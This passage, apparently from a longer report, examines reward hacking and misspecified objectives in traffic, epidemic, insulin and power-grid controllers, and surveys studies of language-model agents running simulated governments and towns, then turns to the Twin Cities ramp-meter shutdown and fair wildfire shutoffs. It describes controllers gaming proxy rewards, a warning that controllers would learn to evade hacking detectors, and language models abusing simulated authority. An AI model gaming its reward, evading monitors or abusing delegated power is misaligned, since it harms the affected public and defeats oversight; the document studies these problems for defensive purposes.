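Pan and colleagues tested whether software could recognise a harmful policy without measuring the true reward, since an operator who could measure it would not need a proxy. They gave each detector a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network that people had checked and found acceptable. The detector ran an unknown policy in the simulator and compared that policy's likely actions with the trusted policy's in the same situations. A large difference counted as a sign that the unknown policy was harmful.

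The detectors used two standard measures of the distance between probability distributions, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger. They took either the average or the range of the distances over a run. Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
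|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, average speed | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, no political cost | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The detector that did best on the epidemic task did worst on the traffic-merge task whose objective had the wrong scope. An operator who did not already know what was wrong with the objective could not tell which detector to use.

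The samples are also small. The epidemic test has six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, so a score of 45.2% means the detector ordered 19 pairs correctly. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward, and the team left out ambiguous policies. Their exclusion made the task easier than it would be in practice.

These detectors measure difference rather than harm, so a controller that had found a much better way to run the merge would also look suspicious. Pan and colleagues warn that if engineers include a detector in training, the controller will learn to evade it, so the detector would have to be built to resist evasion.

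### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues use the difference between policies to prevent reward hacking rather than to detect it. Their method starts from a reference policy, an existing way of running the system. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations the reference policy encounters. They define reward hacking as occurring when a controller optimised for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy.

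They prove a limit on how badly such a controller can do. Let g be its gain over the reference policy on the proxy, and let D measure how differently the two policies spend their time. Then

true gain ≥ [g − √((1 − r²)D)] / r,

where the gains are in standard deviations of each reward under the reference policy. D is zero if both policies meet the same situations and take the same actions equally often. It is 1 if the new policy keeps to half of what the reference policy does, twice as often, and 4 if it keeps to a fifth, five times as often.

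Suppose r is 0.8 and the controller gains one standard deviation on the proxy. If D is 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If D is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement and the true reward may have fallen. The theorem guarantees nothing if the controller does something the reference policy never does. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp and stay there, so a controller that blocked the ramp would make D very large.

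The resulting algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √D. It cannot calculate D directly, so it trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. The more strongly this network associates a situation with the new policy, the larger the penalty for being in it.

ORPO penalises unusual situations as well as unusual actions, because small changes in action can add up. In the insulin simulator, a controller that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost normal at every step, yet the patient's glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range. Developers of language models use a penalty based only on the model's actions, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no such penalty can guarantee an improvement in the true reward in tasks with many steps.

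Their results vary widely between simulators. Each number in the following table is the median of five training runs, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with the best penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

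Without a penalty for departing from the reference policy, the controllers did far worse than that policy in the traffic, insulin and epidemic simulations. In traffic and insulin, the best penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. In the epidemic, the penalty based on the theorem's distance measure achieved only 16%, and the best penalty, which used a different measure, achieved 21%. The penalty may have helped so little there because it also blocks good policies that differ greatly from the reference policy.

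These figures are also optimistic. Laidlaw and colleagues tried penalties of several strengths and reported the one with the best true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody can choose a penalty this way in practice, because the true reward is unknown.

Liu and colleagues propose training a controller to maximise its result under the least favourable true reward that has the stated correlation with the proxy. This leads to a similar penalty but a tighter guarantee. In the example with D equal to 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 standard deviations instead of 0.5. They also trained the second network more thoroughly, because ORPO's controllers still sometimes entered situations that the reference policy never encounters.

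In tests, this method did better than ORPO in the worst case and about as well on the true reward. Choosing the correlation by its worst-case result did not require the true reward, but an operator still has to assume some value for the correlation.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as commute time and acceleration. It can then identify the weights under which the controller would perform worst, which an engineer can use to find weak points in the reward. This version did worse when the true reward included a quantity the designers had left out, as in the epidemic task, where the missing quantity is political cost.

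### Learning a correction from comparisons

Another approach is to correct the proxy itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call their method Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the designer's reward and adds a learned correction:

1. Train a controller on the current reward.
2. Simulate several runs of that controller and several of a reference policy.
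3. Ask which run is better in pairs made up of one of each.
4. Train a network to produce a correction that fits the answers, and add it to the original proxy.
5. Repeat with the corrected reward.

The correction should change as little as possible. If the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the method favours leaving both scores unchanged. If the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the rejected run's score over raising the preferred run's. At the merge, for example, it would learn to penalise standing still on the ramp rather than reward everything human-like drivers do. These biases weaken over successive rounds in case the proxy has other kinds of error.

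Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The method's final controllers outperformed the reference policy in all four environments. The method also matched or beat every rival, including systems that learned a reward from comparisons without starting from a proxy. Its lead over each rival was statistically significant in at least one round in every environment except traffic, though each average covers only three training runs. It also did as well as its rivals when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

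In the insulin simulator, training a controller for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made its results worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward. But the proof assumes that the comparisons contain no mistakes and that training finds the best policy for each reward, and neither is certain in practice.

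### Whose preferences the repairs assume

In the main tests, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the comparisons between runs from the true reward, with some random error, instead of collecting them from people, because paying experts for so many would have cost too much. This is common practice and allows a fair test of the algorithm, but it leaves out deciding whom to ask, which is the hardest part of using the method on a public network. In the epidemic task, each comparison would require someone to judge two complete outbreaks, each lasting 192 simulated days.

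The method also assumes that a single reward explains all the answers. In the merging example, suppose all 20 drivers compare a run with a blocked ramp to a run in which everyone merges, and each prefers the run with the shorter trip for them. Eighteen of them choose the blocked ramp. The standard formula, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also use, turns a difference in score, d, into a probability of preference:

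1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A 90% majority in favour of blocking the ramp corresponds to a reward difference of about 2.2. Asking the public would then teach the controller to block the ramp, which is the behaviour the researchers set out to remove. The comparisons would record that two drivers disagreed, but not that those two lost an hour while the others saved a minute.

Even the researchers disagree about the true goal in the insulin simulator. Pan and colleagues treat the cost of treatment as the true reward and health risk as the flawed proxy, because a patient without much money may prefer the cheapest treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall, so they count this as a failure. Laidlaw and colleagues, like Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, instead treat the patient's health as the true reward and use a flawed proxy that puts saving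 money first. A controller that spends freely to keep a patient healthy is therefore hacking its reward in the first study but doing what the designers want in the other two.

In both versions, optimising one goal can damage another, so the technical result stands. But a mathematical definition of reward hacking cannot settle whether a patient should spend more to reduce the risk. Patients can disagree, and in principle each could have a controller with a different objective. People who share a highway or live through the same lockdown cannot each have their own controller, so someone has to choose one objective for all of them.

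Choosing a reference policy involves a similar decision. In the epidemic simulator, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used one that imitates strategies governments followed during the pandemic. A controller penalised for departing from it would tend to keep those governments' priorities, including any unfair ones. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a controller that continued an existing injustice would not be reward hacking as long as the true reward did not fall below its present level.

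### Language models as planners and officials

The controllers in these experiments are small neural networks that researchers trained for one task. More recent experiments put general-purpose language models in charge of simulated populations. Researchers can describe the goal to a language model in words, but they still score the outcome with numbers.

In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) assigned an AI agent to each of five American states. They instructed each agent to limit the spread of COVID-19 by controlling travel from the other four states. The agents could exchange information before deciding, and a simulator using data from 2020 calculated the consequences.

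In the most successful version, the agents decided how many travellers could come from each state each week, but could not change the six-week total. Total infections were 25.7% lower than in reality and deaths 34.0% lower, and all five states did better. In another version, each agent chose one risky state every two weeks and halved the number of arrivals from it. Infections fell by more than half in Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, but rose by more than 10% in Arizona and Virginia.

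Those two states suffered because travellers whom one state turned away went to another. Each agent's decision made sense for its own state, so this was a problem of scope like those in Pan and colleagues' experiment, though here nobody introduced the harm on purpose. The harm disappeared when all the agents restricted the same state, but they did not always do so, even when they could communicate. A regional total would have hidden the problem, since most states gained.

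The comparison with 2020 is also biased in the AI's favour. Real governments faced political opposition and people who ignored the rules, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation includes neither. A weekly limit on arrivals would mean turning people back at state borders, and the simulation attaches no penalty to that.

Language models can also pursue a planner's goal at the population's expense. *Steering the Herd* (2025) simulates people who make decisions one after another and learn from what earlier people did. A planner can influence their choices without force by controlling how accurate each person's own information is. Language-model planners adapted their strategy to their goal, and planners that exploited how people learn from one another could greatly improve their own results. The population gained if its interests matched the planner's and could lose if they did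 not.

Work on economic policy and power grids has so far mostly tested whether language models can do the job. *LLM Economist* (2025) has a language model set seven tax brackets for 100 simulated workers, who decide how many hours to work, and scores the result by social welfare. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025) combines a language model with reinforcement learning to run a simulated grid, where the controller may have more than 60,000 possible actions. Its reward combines security with efficiency, measured as load divided by power generated. If a blackout halved both load and generation, this ratio would not change, so the security term would have to discourage the blackout.

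*Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) restricts the language model much more. The model can set only economic limits on electricity trades between neighbours in a simulated market, with the goal of making the burden of energy costs more equal across households. A separate program, which is not a language model, then adjusts every trade to what the wires can safely carry. The simulated grid stayed within its limits throughout.

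This check protects equipment but not people's interests, so the paper also compares results across income groups. It would count a policy as a failure if the policy reduced overall inequality while harming one group.

Other researchers give agents formal authority and look for abuse of power rather than a badly chosen objective. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had language models play institutions such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament. They tried three systems of government, labelled communist, socialist and federal. These are simplified templates with different concentrations of power and oversight, and the results are not evidence about real countries. Another language model read the transcripts and marked rule-breaking and corruption.

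Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at least one governance failure in 80% of its runs under the federal template but in only 10% under the socialist one, which spreads authority more widely. GPT-5 mini's rates were 75% and 30%. S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of an institution matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail almost every time. But the best structure partly depends on the model. Claude did better under the communist template than under the federal one, while GPT-5 mini did worse. The smallest Qwen model had failures in 70% to 100% of runs, and a larger one had failures in every run under all three templates. Simple safeguards reduced the risk in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe abuse.

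The scoring makes these rates look high, because one bad passage fails a whole run and longer runs have more chances to fail. The judge can also make mistakes, although it agreed substantially with people on a sample of 200 passages. The study supports testing an AI system together with the rules and oversight it will work under, but does not show how often such systems would abuse real authority.

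Experiments with simulated towns have produced more dramatic results, but the evidence is weaker. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, argue that short tests miss problems that take weeks to develop, such as gradual changes in an agent's behaviour. Their company, Emergence AI, had groups of ten agents run towns for up to 15 days, with tools for voting and managing resources. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's town, all ten agents survived and no crimes were recorded, according to Gizmodo. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reported that Grok's town had 180 crimes and died out within four days. But there were only five simulations, each with a different model, and Gizmodo noted that the project did not seem to define a crime, so the results are too limited to rank the models by how well they govern.

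In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), groups of agents that share a limited resource can propose rules, vote on them, and penalise or expel members. Self-government helped the groups survive when the resource was plentiful, but not when scarcity became fatal.

Punishment can also make a population look more willing than it is. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had language models choose whether to contribute to a shared fund. Grok cooperated 16% of the time on its own and 100% of the time once a manager could punish it. When every agent came from the same model family, the first manager they elected stayed in power indefinitely. A controller optimising for the cooperation rate would have a strong reason to introduce punishment, and the resulting 100% rate would not show whether anyone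 had agreed.

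## Ramp meters in the Twin Cities

Ramp meters hold cars back before they join a freeway, much as the AI in Pan and colleagues' merging experiment learned to do. In 2000 the Minnesota legislature had every meter in Minneapolis and Saint Paul, the Twin Cities, switched off for a study. The shutdown was a natural experiment on a population-level objective, since researchers could compare the same roads with and without a controller that traded some drivers' time for that of others. The controller was conventional software, not AI.

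### How waiting can save time

A ramp meter is a traffic light at the entrance to a freeway. It usually lets cars go one or two at a time so that they don't all merge at once. When the freeway is nearly full, the meter releases cars more slowly than they arrive, and a queue forms on the ramp. This can save time overall because a jammed freeway carries fewer vehicles an hour than one flowing just below capacity.

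In an invented example, a bottleneck can carry 4,000 vehicles an hour when traffic flows freely but only 3,600 once it jams. For one hour, 3,400 vehicles arrive along the freeway and 800 from a ramp. The flows then drop to 2,400 and 600 an hour. Without a meter, the road jams during the first hour and takes another hour to clear. A meter that releases only 600 vehicles from the ramp in the first hour prevents the jam.

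| | No meter | Meter |
|---|---|---|
| Total delay (vehicle-hours) | 600 | 120 |
| Average delay for ramp drivers | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Average delay for freeway drivers | 5 minutes | None |

The meter removes 80% of the delay but leaves the ramp drivers, who wait up to 15 minutes, worse off. The whole saving comes from preventing the jam. If the bottleneck could still carry 4,000 vehicles an hour with a queue behind it, total delay would be 120 vehicle-hours with or without the meter, and the meter would only move the delay from everyone to the people on the ramp.

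### Twenty minutes on the ramp

The Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) first tested ramp meters in 1969. By 2000 it had about 430 along 210 miles of freeway, according to *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001), a report on the meters' shutdown by the consulting firm Cambridge Systematics. David Levinson, who studied the meters at the University of Minnesota, tells their history in streets.mn's *Metering Motoring* (2014). The department saw meters as a much cheaper way to add capacity than building lanes. But traffic kept growing, and by the late 1990s drivers at some ramps were waiting 20 minutes or more. MnDOT's chief ramp meter engineer told a newspaper that drivers with no faster route were people "I would encourage to change jobs or change houses".

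Levinson writes that the engineers did not consider ramp delay an important measure. If the freeway carried more vehicles at higher speeds, they concluded that total delay had fallen. They were therefore using freeway performance as a proxy for everyone's travel time, and it could look good even where drivers lost more time in ramp queues than the meters saved. Levinson took part in this dispute as well as writing its history. MnDOT funded the university's research on the meters, and the university researchers were later excluded from the shutdown study, along with many of the department's own engineers.

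Dick Day, a state senator from a rural town outside the metered area, campaigned to turn the meters off. MnDOT responded by commissioning three university studies, which would have relied on simulations, existing data and comparisons with other cities. The engineers believed a real shutdown would be "catastrophic", but the legislature ordered one in May 2000.

### The shutdown

Cambridge Systematics collected data for five weeks with the meters running. On 16 October 2000 MnDOT set them all to flashing yellow, and the team collected data for another five weeks. The public learned the date only a week ahead, so few people could change their habits before the first measurements ended. The meters stayed off until 8 December.

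The team focused on four freeway corridors that represented different kinds of route. Cambridge Systematics sent out seven cars whose drivers kept pace with traffic by overtaking as many vehicles as overtook them. Observers at the ramps recorded when each vehicle joined and left the queue. Sensors in the road counted traffic, and interviewers surveyed travellers before and during the shutdown.

| Average for a peak period | Meters on | Meters off | Change |
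|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway speed (mph) | 53.5 | 46.1 | −14% |
| Freeway travel time over about nine miles (minutes) | 10.8 | 13.2 | +22% |
| Freeway vehicles per corridor | 14,442 | 13,168 | −9% |
| Time on the ramp (minutes) | 2.6 | 0.3 | −2.3 minutes |

Crashes on the metered freeways at peak times rose from 261 to 476. Some increase was normal, because the days were getting shorter and the weather worse. Crashes had risen by 44.5% between the same two periods in 1998 and 1999, so the team expected 377. The actual number was 26% higher. Cambridge Systematics found that crashes causing only property damage were 33% above the expected level. Injury crashes were about 3% above it, but there were too few to support a firm conclusion, and nobody died in either period.

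Part of the rise may have been temporary. People in the study's focus groups noticed that local drivers had grown used to the meters and did not know how to merge without them.

The 9% drop in traffic is harder to interpret. Some drivers left home earlier, and others probably took local streets the team was not monitoring. Zhang and Levinson (2002), in *Estimation of Demand Response to Ramp Metering*, found that people moved long trips other than commutes outside peak hours. The comparison of travel times leaves out any inconvenience these changes caused drivers.

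The shutdown had no control group, because all the region's meters were off at the same time. It was also too short to show whether people would eventually move house or change jobs. But it measured how drivers actually behaved, which the simulations MnDOT preferred could not do.

### What made up the $40 million

Cambridge Systematics estimated the meters' value to the whole region by applying the four corridors' results to similar freeways and converting those results to dollars.

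| Effect of the meters in a year | Value (million dollars) |
|---|---|
| 25,121 hours of travel time saved | 0.25 |
| 2.58 million hours of unexpected delay avoided | 25.4 |
| 1,041 crashes avoided | 18.2 |
| 1,161 tons of pollution avoided | 4.1 |
| 5.5 million extra gallons of fuel used | −8.0 |
| Total | 40.0 |

The study judged the meters good value at about $2.6 million a year, or $7.9 million with the rest of the region's congestion equipment. An evaluator who counted only travel time would have concluded the opposite, because the meters save about 100 hours per working day across the whole region, worth a tenth of what they cost. Travel time and fuel together amount to a loss of $7.7 million.

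The saving is so small because the ramp queues used up most of the time gained on the freeway. The team calculated that, in each peak period on an average corridor, the meters saved drivers 590 hours on the freeway but delayed them by 516 hours on the ramps. The net gain of about 73 hours is 18 seconds for each vehicle on the freeway.

Averages also hide large differences between routes. Repeating the calculation with each route's own measurements gives these results, with the last column rounded to the nearest ten:

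| Route and peak | Minutes saved per freeway vehicle | Minutes lost per ramp vehicle | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-494 northbound, afternoon | 1.3 | 3.7 | −170 |
| I-494 southbound, morning | 4.9 | 2.8 | +540 |
| I-35W northbound, morning | 0.8 | 3.1 | −240 |
| I-94 eastbound, afternoon | 2.6 | 1.3 | +300 |
| I-94 westbound, morning | 3.0 | 1.3 | +340 |
| I-94 westbound, afternoon | 3.0 | 2.8 | −320 |
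| I-35E northbound, afternoon | 0.5 | 1.2 | −40 |
| I-35E southbound, morning | 3.6 | 2.2 | +600 |

The meters sped up freeway traffic on all eight routes but increased drivers' overall travel time on four of them. An engineer who looked only at freeway speeds would have counted all eight as successes.

These sums also count a minute in a ramp queue as no worse than a minute of driving. With the average corridor's figures, the time saving disappears if drivers mind waiting 14% more than driving. They probably do, since people in the focus groups preferred moving slowly to sitting at a meter. They pointed out that drivers can leave a congested freeway at the next exit but are stuck once they are in a ramp queue.

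Reliability is the largest benefit of metering and the least certain. The team measured how much travel times varied around their average and counted any reduction in that variation as unexpected delay avoided. Without meters, freeway times varied almost twice as much, but time on the ramps became far more predictable. On the corridor averages, these effects nearly cancel, and metering has a net reliability benefit of about 43 hours per peak period, less than the 73 hours saved in ordinary travel time. In the regional total, however, the reliability benefit is about 100 times the travel time benefit. That total comes from a spreadsheet model which, as Cambridge Systematics explains, applied percentage changes in speed variability to every metered stretch of freeway.

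*Travel Time Variability After A Shock* (Zhang and Levinson, 2001) studied afternoon traffic on several of the freeways and put the reliability benefit at only about 37% of the benefit from shorter average journeys. Cambridge Systematics considered its own figure cautious, because other research values an hour of unexpected delay at up to three times an ordinary hour. But using a higher value per hour would not correct an error in the number of hours.

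If reliability is given no value, the total falls to $14.6 million, which still exceeds the cost of the meters. The meters then justify their cost only if prevented crashes are counted, because the total is otherwise a loss of $3.6 million.

The fuel figure is doubtful too. The team used a simple formula that assumes slower traffic burns less fuel and ignores the extra fuel used in stop-and-go driving. Studies in four other areas found that meters saved fuel. Cambridge Systematics' follow-up report, *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation*, gives the extra fuel used with metering as 22,246 gallons instead of 5.5 million, yet still puts the total benefit at about $40 million. With the smaller fuel figure, the total should be about $48 million.

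### Who gained and who waited

In the four corridors, only 54% of peak travellers regularly stopped at a working meter. The other 46% joined the freeway outside the metered area, used a ramp where the meter was flashing yellow, or took a carpool bypass lane, so they benefited from the faster freeway without waiting at a meter.

Among those who did wait, the length of the trip mattered most. The meters saved about two and a half minutes over nine miles, so a driver with an average wait had to travel more than eight miles on the freeway to save time overall. After a 20-minute wait, a driver would have had to travel more than 70 miles. Levinson and Zhang (2004) found in *Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters* that the meters on Highway 169 helped trips of more than three exits and hurt shorter ones. In *Ramp meters on trial* (2006), they concluded that metering may not shorten whole trips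 at all once ramp delays are included.

The burden therefore fell on people making short trips, often near the city centres, while people who lived far out and drove a long way gained the most. Cambridge Systematics lists this as a known drawback of metering, along with the incentive to make longer trips. Travellers who started furthest from the centre were the most likely to think traffic had got worse during the shutdown, and the least likely to want it to continue.

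Better software would not necessarily have treated drivers more equally. In *Measuring the Equity and Efficiency of Ramp Meters*, Levinson, Zhang and Sheikh (2004) modelled freeway traffic mathematically and found that the most efficient control algorithm was also the least equitable. Like the power controller that always cut off the same district, a meter controller that minimises total travel time will keep delaying drivers at whichever ramp does most to protect the bottleneck.

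### A limit on waiting

After the shutdown, Cambridge Systematics recommended that MnDOT balance efficiency against safety and "public consensus regarding queue length at meters". The department adopted the constraints that nobody should wait more than four minutes on a local ramp, or two minutes on a ramp connecting two freeways, and that queues must not back up onto neighbouring roads.

In the invented example, a cap like this would let the ramp hold back only about 53 cars, and the freeway would jam after 16 minutes. Total delay would be about 410 vehicle-hours, compared with 120 for the meter without a cap and 600 with no meter, so the cap gives up about 60% of the saving. Sharing the wait between ramps reduces this loss. If the same total traffic reached the bottleneck through four ramps as busy as this one, they could hold back 200 cars between them and prevent the jam without anyone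 waiting more than four minutes.

The software that MnDOT used to apply the cap, called Stratified Zone Metering, is also conventional. According to the Minnesota Local Road Research Board's *Improving Minneapolis/St. Paul's Ramp Metering System for Smoother Traffic Flow*, it divides the freeway into zones and is designed to keep the traffic entering each zone from exceeding the traffic leaving it. It also estimates the queue on each ramp, and a wrong estimate can make drivers wait too long or let too many cars onto the freeway. In simulations, researchers improved these estimates and other settings and cut total travel time by nearly 5% while keeping to the four-minute limit. Some of the delay that seems to come from a fairness rule may therefore come from a poorly tuned controller.

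### What shorter waits cost

The evaluations did not directly measure the cap's drawbacks, because MnDOT first spent a period metering traffic much more lightly. When the meters came back in December 2000, the department left some off and ran the others for only four hours a day. It also released cars so quickly that Cambridge Systematics reported no ramp queues on the routes it studied in September 2001.

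Freeway speeds that year were 5–10% lower than in 2000, and the freeways carried 5% less traffic. Crashes from January to July were 15% above the average for the same months in the three previous years. These figures give a rough estimate of the harm done by abolishing the queues. The cap probably did less harm, since it allows waits of up to four minutes. Other changes between the two years could have affected the comparison, and the 2001 fieldwork ran from 10 to 28 September, when the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington disrupted ordinary travel.

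Public opinion shifted while the freeways were running worse:

| What travellers wanted | Before the shutdown | During the shutdown | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the meters as they were | About 20% | About 10% | 26% |
| Change how they worked | About 60% | About 70% | 60% |
| Turn them off for good | About 20% | About 20% | 14% |

In 2001, the 26% who wanted to keep the meters as they were supported the lighter metering, which had no queues, rather than a return to the old system. U.S. DOT's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002), a summary of the study, attributes the fall in support for a permanent shutdown to the shorter waits.

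The focus groups help explain why slower freeways were acceptable. Cambridge Systematics reports that in the sessions before the shutdown, most people accepted waits of two to five minutes and could tolerate up to eight, but found more than ten very frustrating. During the shutdown, some did not mind the extra congestion because they felt in control of their route. When the moderator asked participants to choose between the old metering, no metering and a modified system, nobody chose the old metering.

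### Making a long wait count for more

A cap treats a wait of three minutes and 59 seconds as acceptable and one of four minutes and one second as forbidden. Zhang and Levinson (2005), in *Balancing Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Meters*, instead proposed changing the objective so that the controller minimises weighted travel time. Under certain assumptions, this is the same as minimising

the sum over all drivers of w(d) × d,

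where d is a driver's delay on the ramp and the weight, w, depends on the length of that delay. If w is always 1, the sum is simply total ramp delay. If w rises with d, long waits count for more than their share. For example, if w equals d in minutes, one driver waiting 20 minutes scores 400, while ten drivers waiting two minutes each score only 40, although the total wait is the same.

The weights apply to waiting time the same idea that alpha-fairness applies to benefits, and the designer still has to choose how steeply they rise. Zhang and Levinson developed a family of control strategies that place different emphasis on equity and demonstrated them in a traffic simulator. Unlike a cap, a weighted objective does not guarantee anyone a maximum wait.

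### Equitable metering in 2026

Newer work tries to share out delay without a central optimiser. Riehl, Alami Badissi and colleagues (2026), in *C-EQ-ALINEA*, start from ALINEA, a widely used metering rule that adjusts each ramp separately:

new rate = old rate + K × (target occupancy − measured occupancy).

Occupancy is the share of time that vehicles cover a sensor in the road just past the ramp, and K sets how strongly the meter reacts. If the freeway is emptier than the target, the meter lets in more cars. C-EQ-ALINEA adds a second correction:

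K_c × (weighted average of neighbouring ramps' rates − this ramp's old rate).

Closer neighbours have more weight. With K_c at 0.1, a ramp that releases 300 cars an hour next to ramps averaging 600 would release 30 more. The rule pulls neighbouring ramps towards similar rates without machine learning. Riehl and colleagues chose this approach partly because controllers trained by reinforcement learning need a lot of data and are hard to interpret.

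They tested it in a simulation of Amsterdam's 32-kilometre A10 ring road and averaged ten runs. The last column of the table shows their best version, in which the calculation for each ramp included three neighbours in each direction. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal average delays were across ramps, with zero meaning they were all the same.

| 10 am to 6 pm | No meters | ALINEA | C-EQ-ALINEA |
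|---|---|---|---|
| Total delay (hours) | 3,591 | 2,230 | 1,479 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.264 | 0.235 | 0.189 |
| Average delay at the worst ramp (seconds) | 550 | 330 | 259 |
| Vehicles that entered the network | 44,994 | 44,812 | 40,798 |

Compared with no meters, total delay fell by 59%, inequality by 28% and delay at the worst ramp by 53%. Efficiency and equity improved together, which is consistent with the finding by Levinson and colleagues that the most efficient algorithm is the least equitable, because their finding concerns an algorithm that has already reached the minimum total travel time. Travel time under ALINEA is well above that minimum, so a better rule can still improve both efficiency and equity.

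However, when the calculation for each ramp included only one neighbour on either side and scaled the weights by local distances, delays were less equal than with no meters.

The last row of the table raises a more serious doubt, because about 4,000 fewer vehicles entered the network with C-EQ-ALINEA than with ordinary ALINEA. Riehl and colleagues regard this as preserving throughput, but they acknowledge that their method assumes the ramps have enough room for the queues. If the missing vehicles were waiting outside the simulated network, the delay total may not include their wait. An uncounted wait averaging about 11 minutes per vehicle would cancel the improvement over ALINEA.

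## Power shutoffs and remotely controlled thermostats

Households cannot switch to another power grid the way drivers could avoid the Twin Cities' ramp meters by taking another road. When power is short, or when a live line might start a fire, a utility can cut off a whole area whether or not residents agree. It can also pay customers to let it turn down their air conditioners. This voluntary method came to resemble the compulsory one in August 2022, when Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest utility, stopped about 22,000 enrolled customers from changing their own thermostats.

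### Choosing which lines to switch off

Power lines sometimes start wildfires, so utilities in dry regions switch some of them off in dangerous weather, which is called a public safety power shutoff. A utility typically switches off every line whose local fire risk exceeds a fixed threshold. In *Sharing the Load*, Kody, West and Molzahn (2022) instead used a program that considers the whole network when choosing which lines to switch off. The program uses conventional optimisation, not AI, and they tested it only in simulation.

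Each day the program decides which lines to leave on, how much each generator produces, and how much demand goes unmet at each junction of the network. It has to respect the limits of the generators and lines, and it minimises

α × (share of demand not supplied) + (1 − α) × (share of fire risk remaining).

The operator sets α, which determines how the program weighs electricity supply against fire risk. Kody and colleagues used 0.3 on the most dangerous days and 0.6 on the safest. At 0.3, the program will cut supply by one percentage point if that removes more than 0.43 points of risk. At 0.6, the same cut has to remove more than 1.5 points.

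The total fire risk is the sum of the risks of the lines left on, so swapping one line for another of similar risk hardly changes the total but can completely change who loses power. The test network's 120 lines allow an enormous number of combinations, many of which score almost the same. The program also stops searching once it has an answer within 1% of the best possible score, so which community loses power may depend on where the search happened to stop.

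The same places can also lose power repeatedly, as in the two-district example. Fire risk depends partly on terrain and the length of a line, which don't change from day to day. If two lines are equally risky, and switching off the first would deprive town A of 50 MWh while switching off the second would deprive town B of 51 MWh, the program will cut off A every day.

### The price of spreading the cuts

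To prevent this, Kody and colleagues solve the problem twice a day. The first solution ignores fairness. The second may leave at most 5% more fire risk than the first, and it minimises

β × (share of demand not supplied) + (1 − β) × (unfairness).

They tried three measures of unfairness. The first is the largest cumulative loss at any junction. The second multiplies each new cut by that junction's past losses, with older losses counting for less. The third is the difference between the largest and smallest cumulative losses across junctions.

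With the second measure and β at 0.75, the program would alternate shutoffs between the two towns, because once A has lost power, cutting it again carries a penalty far larger than the 1 MWh saved by sparing B.

The simulation covered ten days of high fire risk in June 2021. It used real demand data and fire forecasts, but an invented network placed in southern California, Arizona and Nevada.

| Method | Demand not supplied | Fire risk removed |
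|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 13.7% | 92.8% |
| Penalty for repeated cuts (β = 0.75) | 14.7% | 92.5% |
| Smallest gap between junctions (β = 0.25) | 43.7% | 92.5% |

Penalising repeated power cuts spread the losses more evenly but reduced supply by one percentage point, which increased unserved electricity by about 7%. The remaining fire risk rose from 7.2% to 7.5%, a relative increase of about 4% that is probably smaller than the error in the forecasts.

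The last row shows how a fairness term can itself be a misspecified objective. If A loses 50 MWh and B loses nothing, the program can close the gap by cutting power to B as well, which helps nobody in A. Kody and colleagues suspect this is why the program left more than 40% of demand unmet. The same fairness measure gave more reasonable results when they put more weight on total supply.

Even the better version compares megawatt-hours lost at each junction rather than effects on people, so a small town that loses all its power can appear better off than a city that loses a tenth. The test network also has unusually many generators and alternative routes, which makes it easier to switch lines off and still supply most customers. On a real grid, the trade-offs involved in making shutoffs fair could be quite different.

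### The curse of aggregation

A fairer plan needs information about who lives at each junction. Governments often combine facts such as income, health and housing into a vulnerability index, which rates each neighbourhood. *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids* (Pollack, Piansky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such indices protect the people they are meant to.

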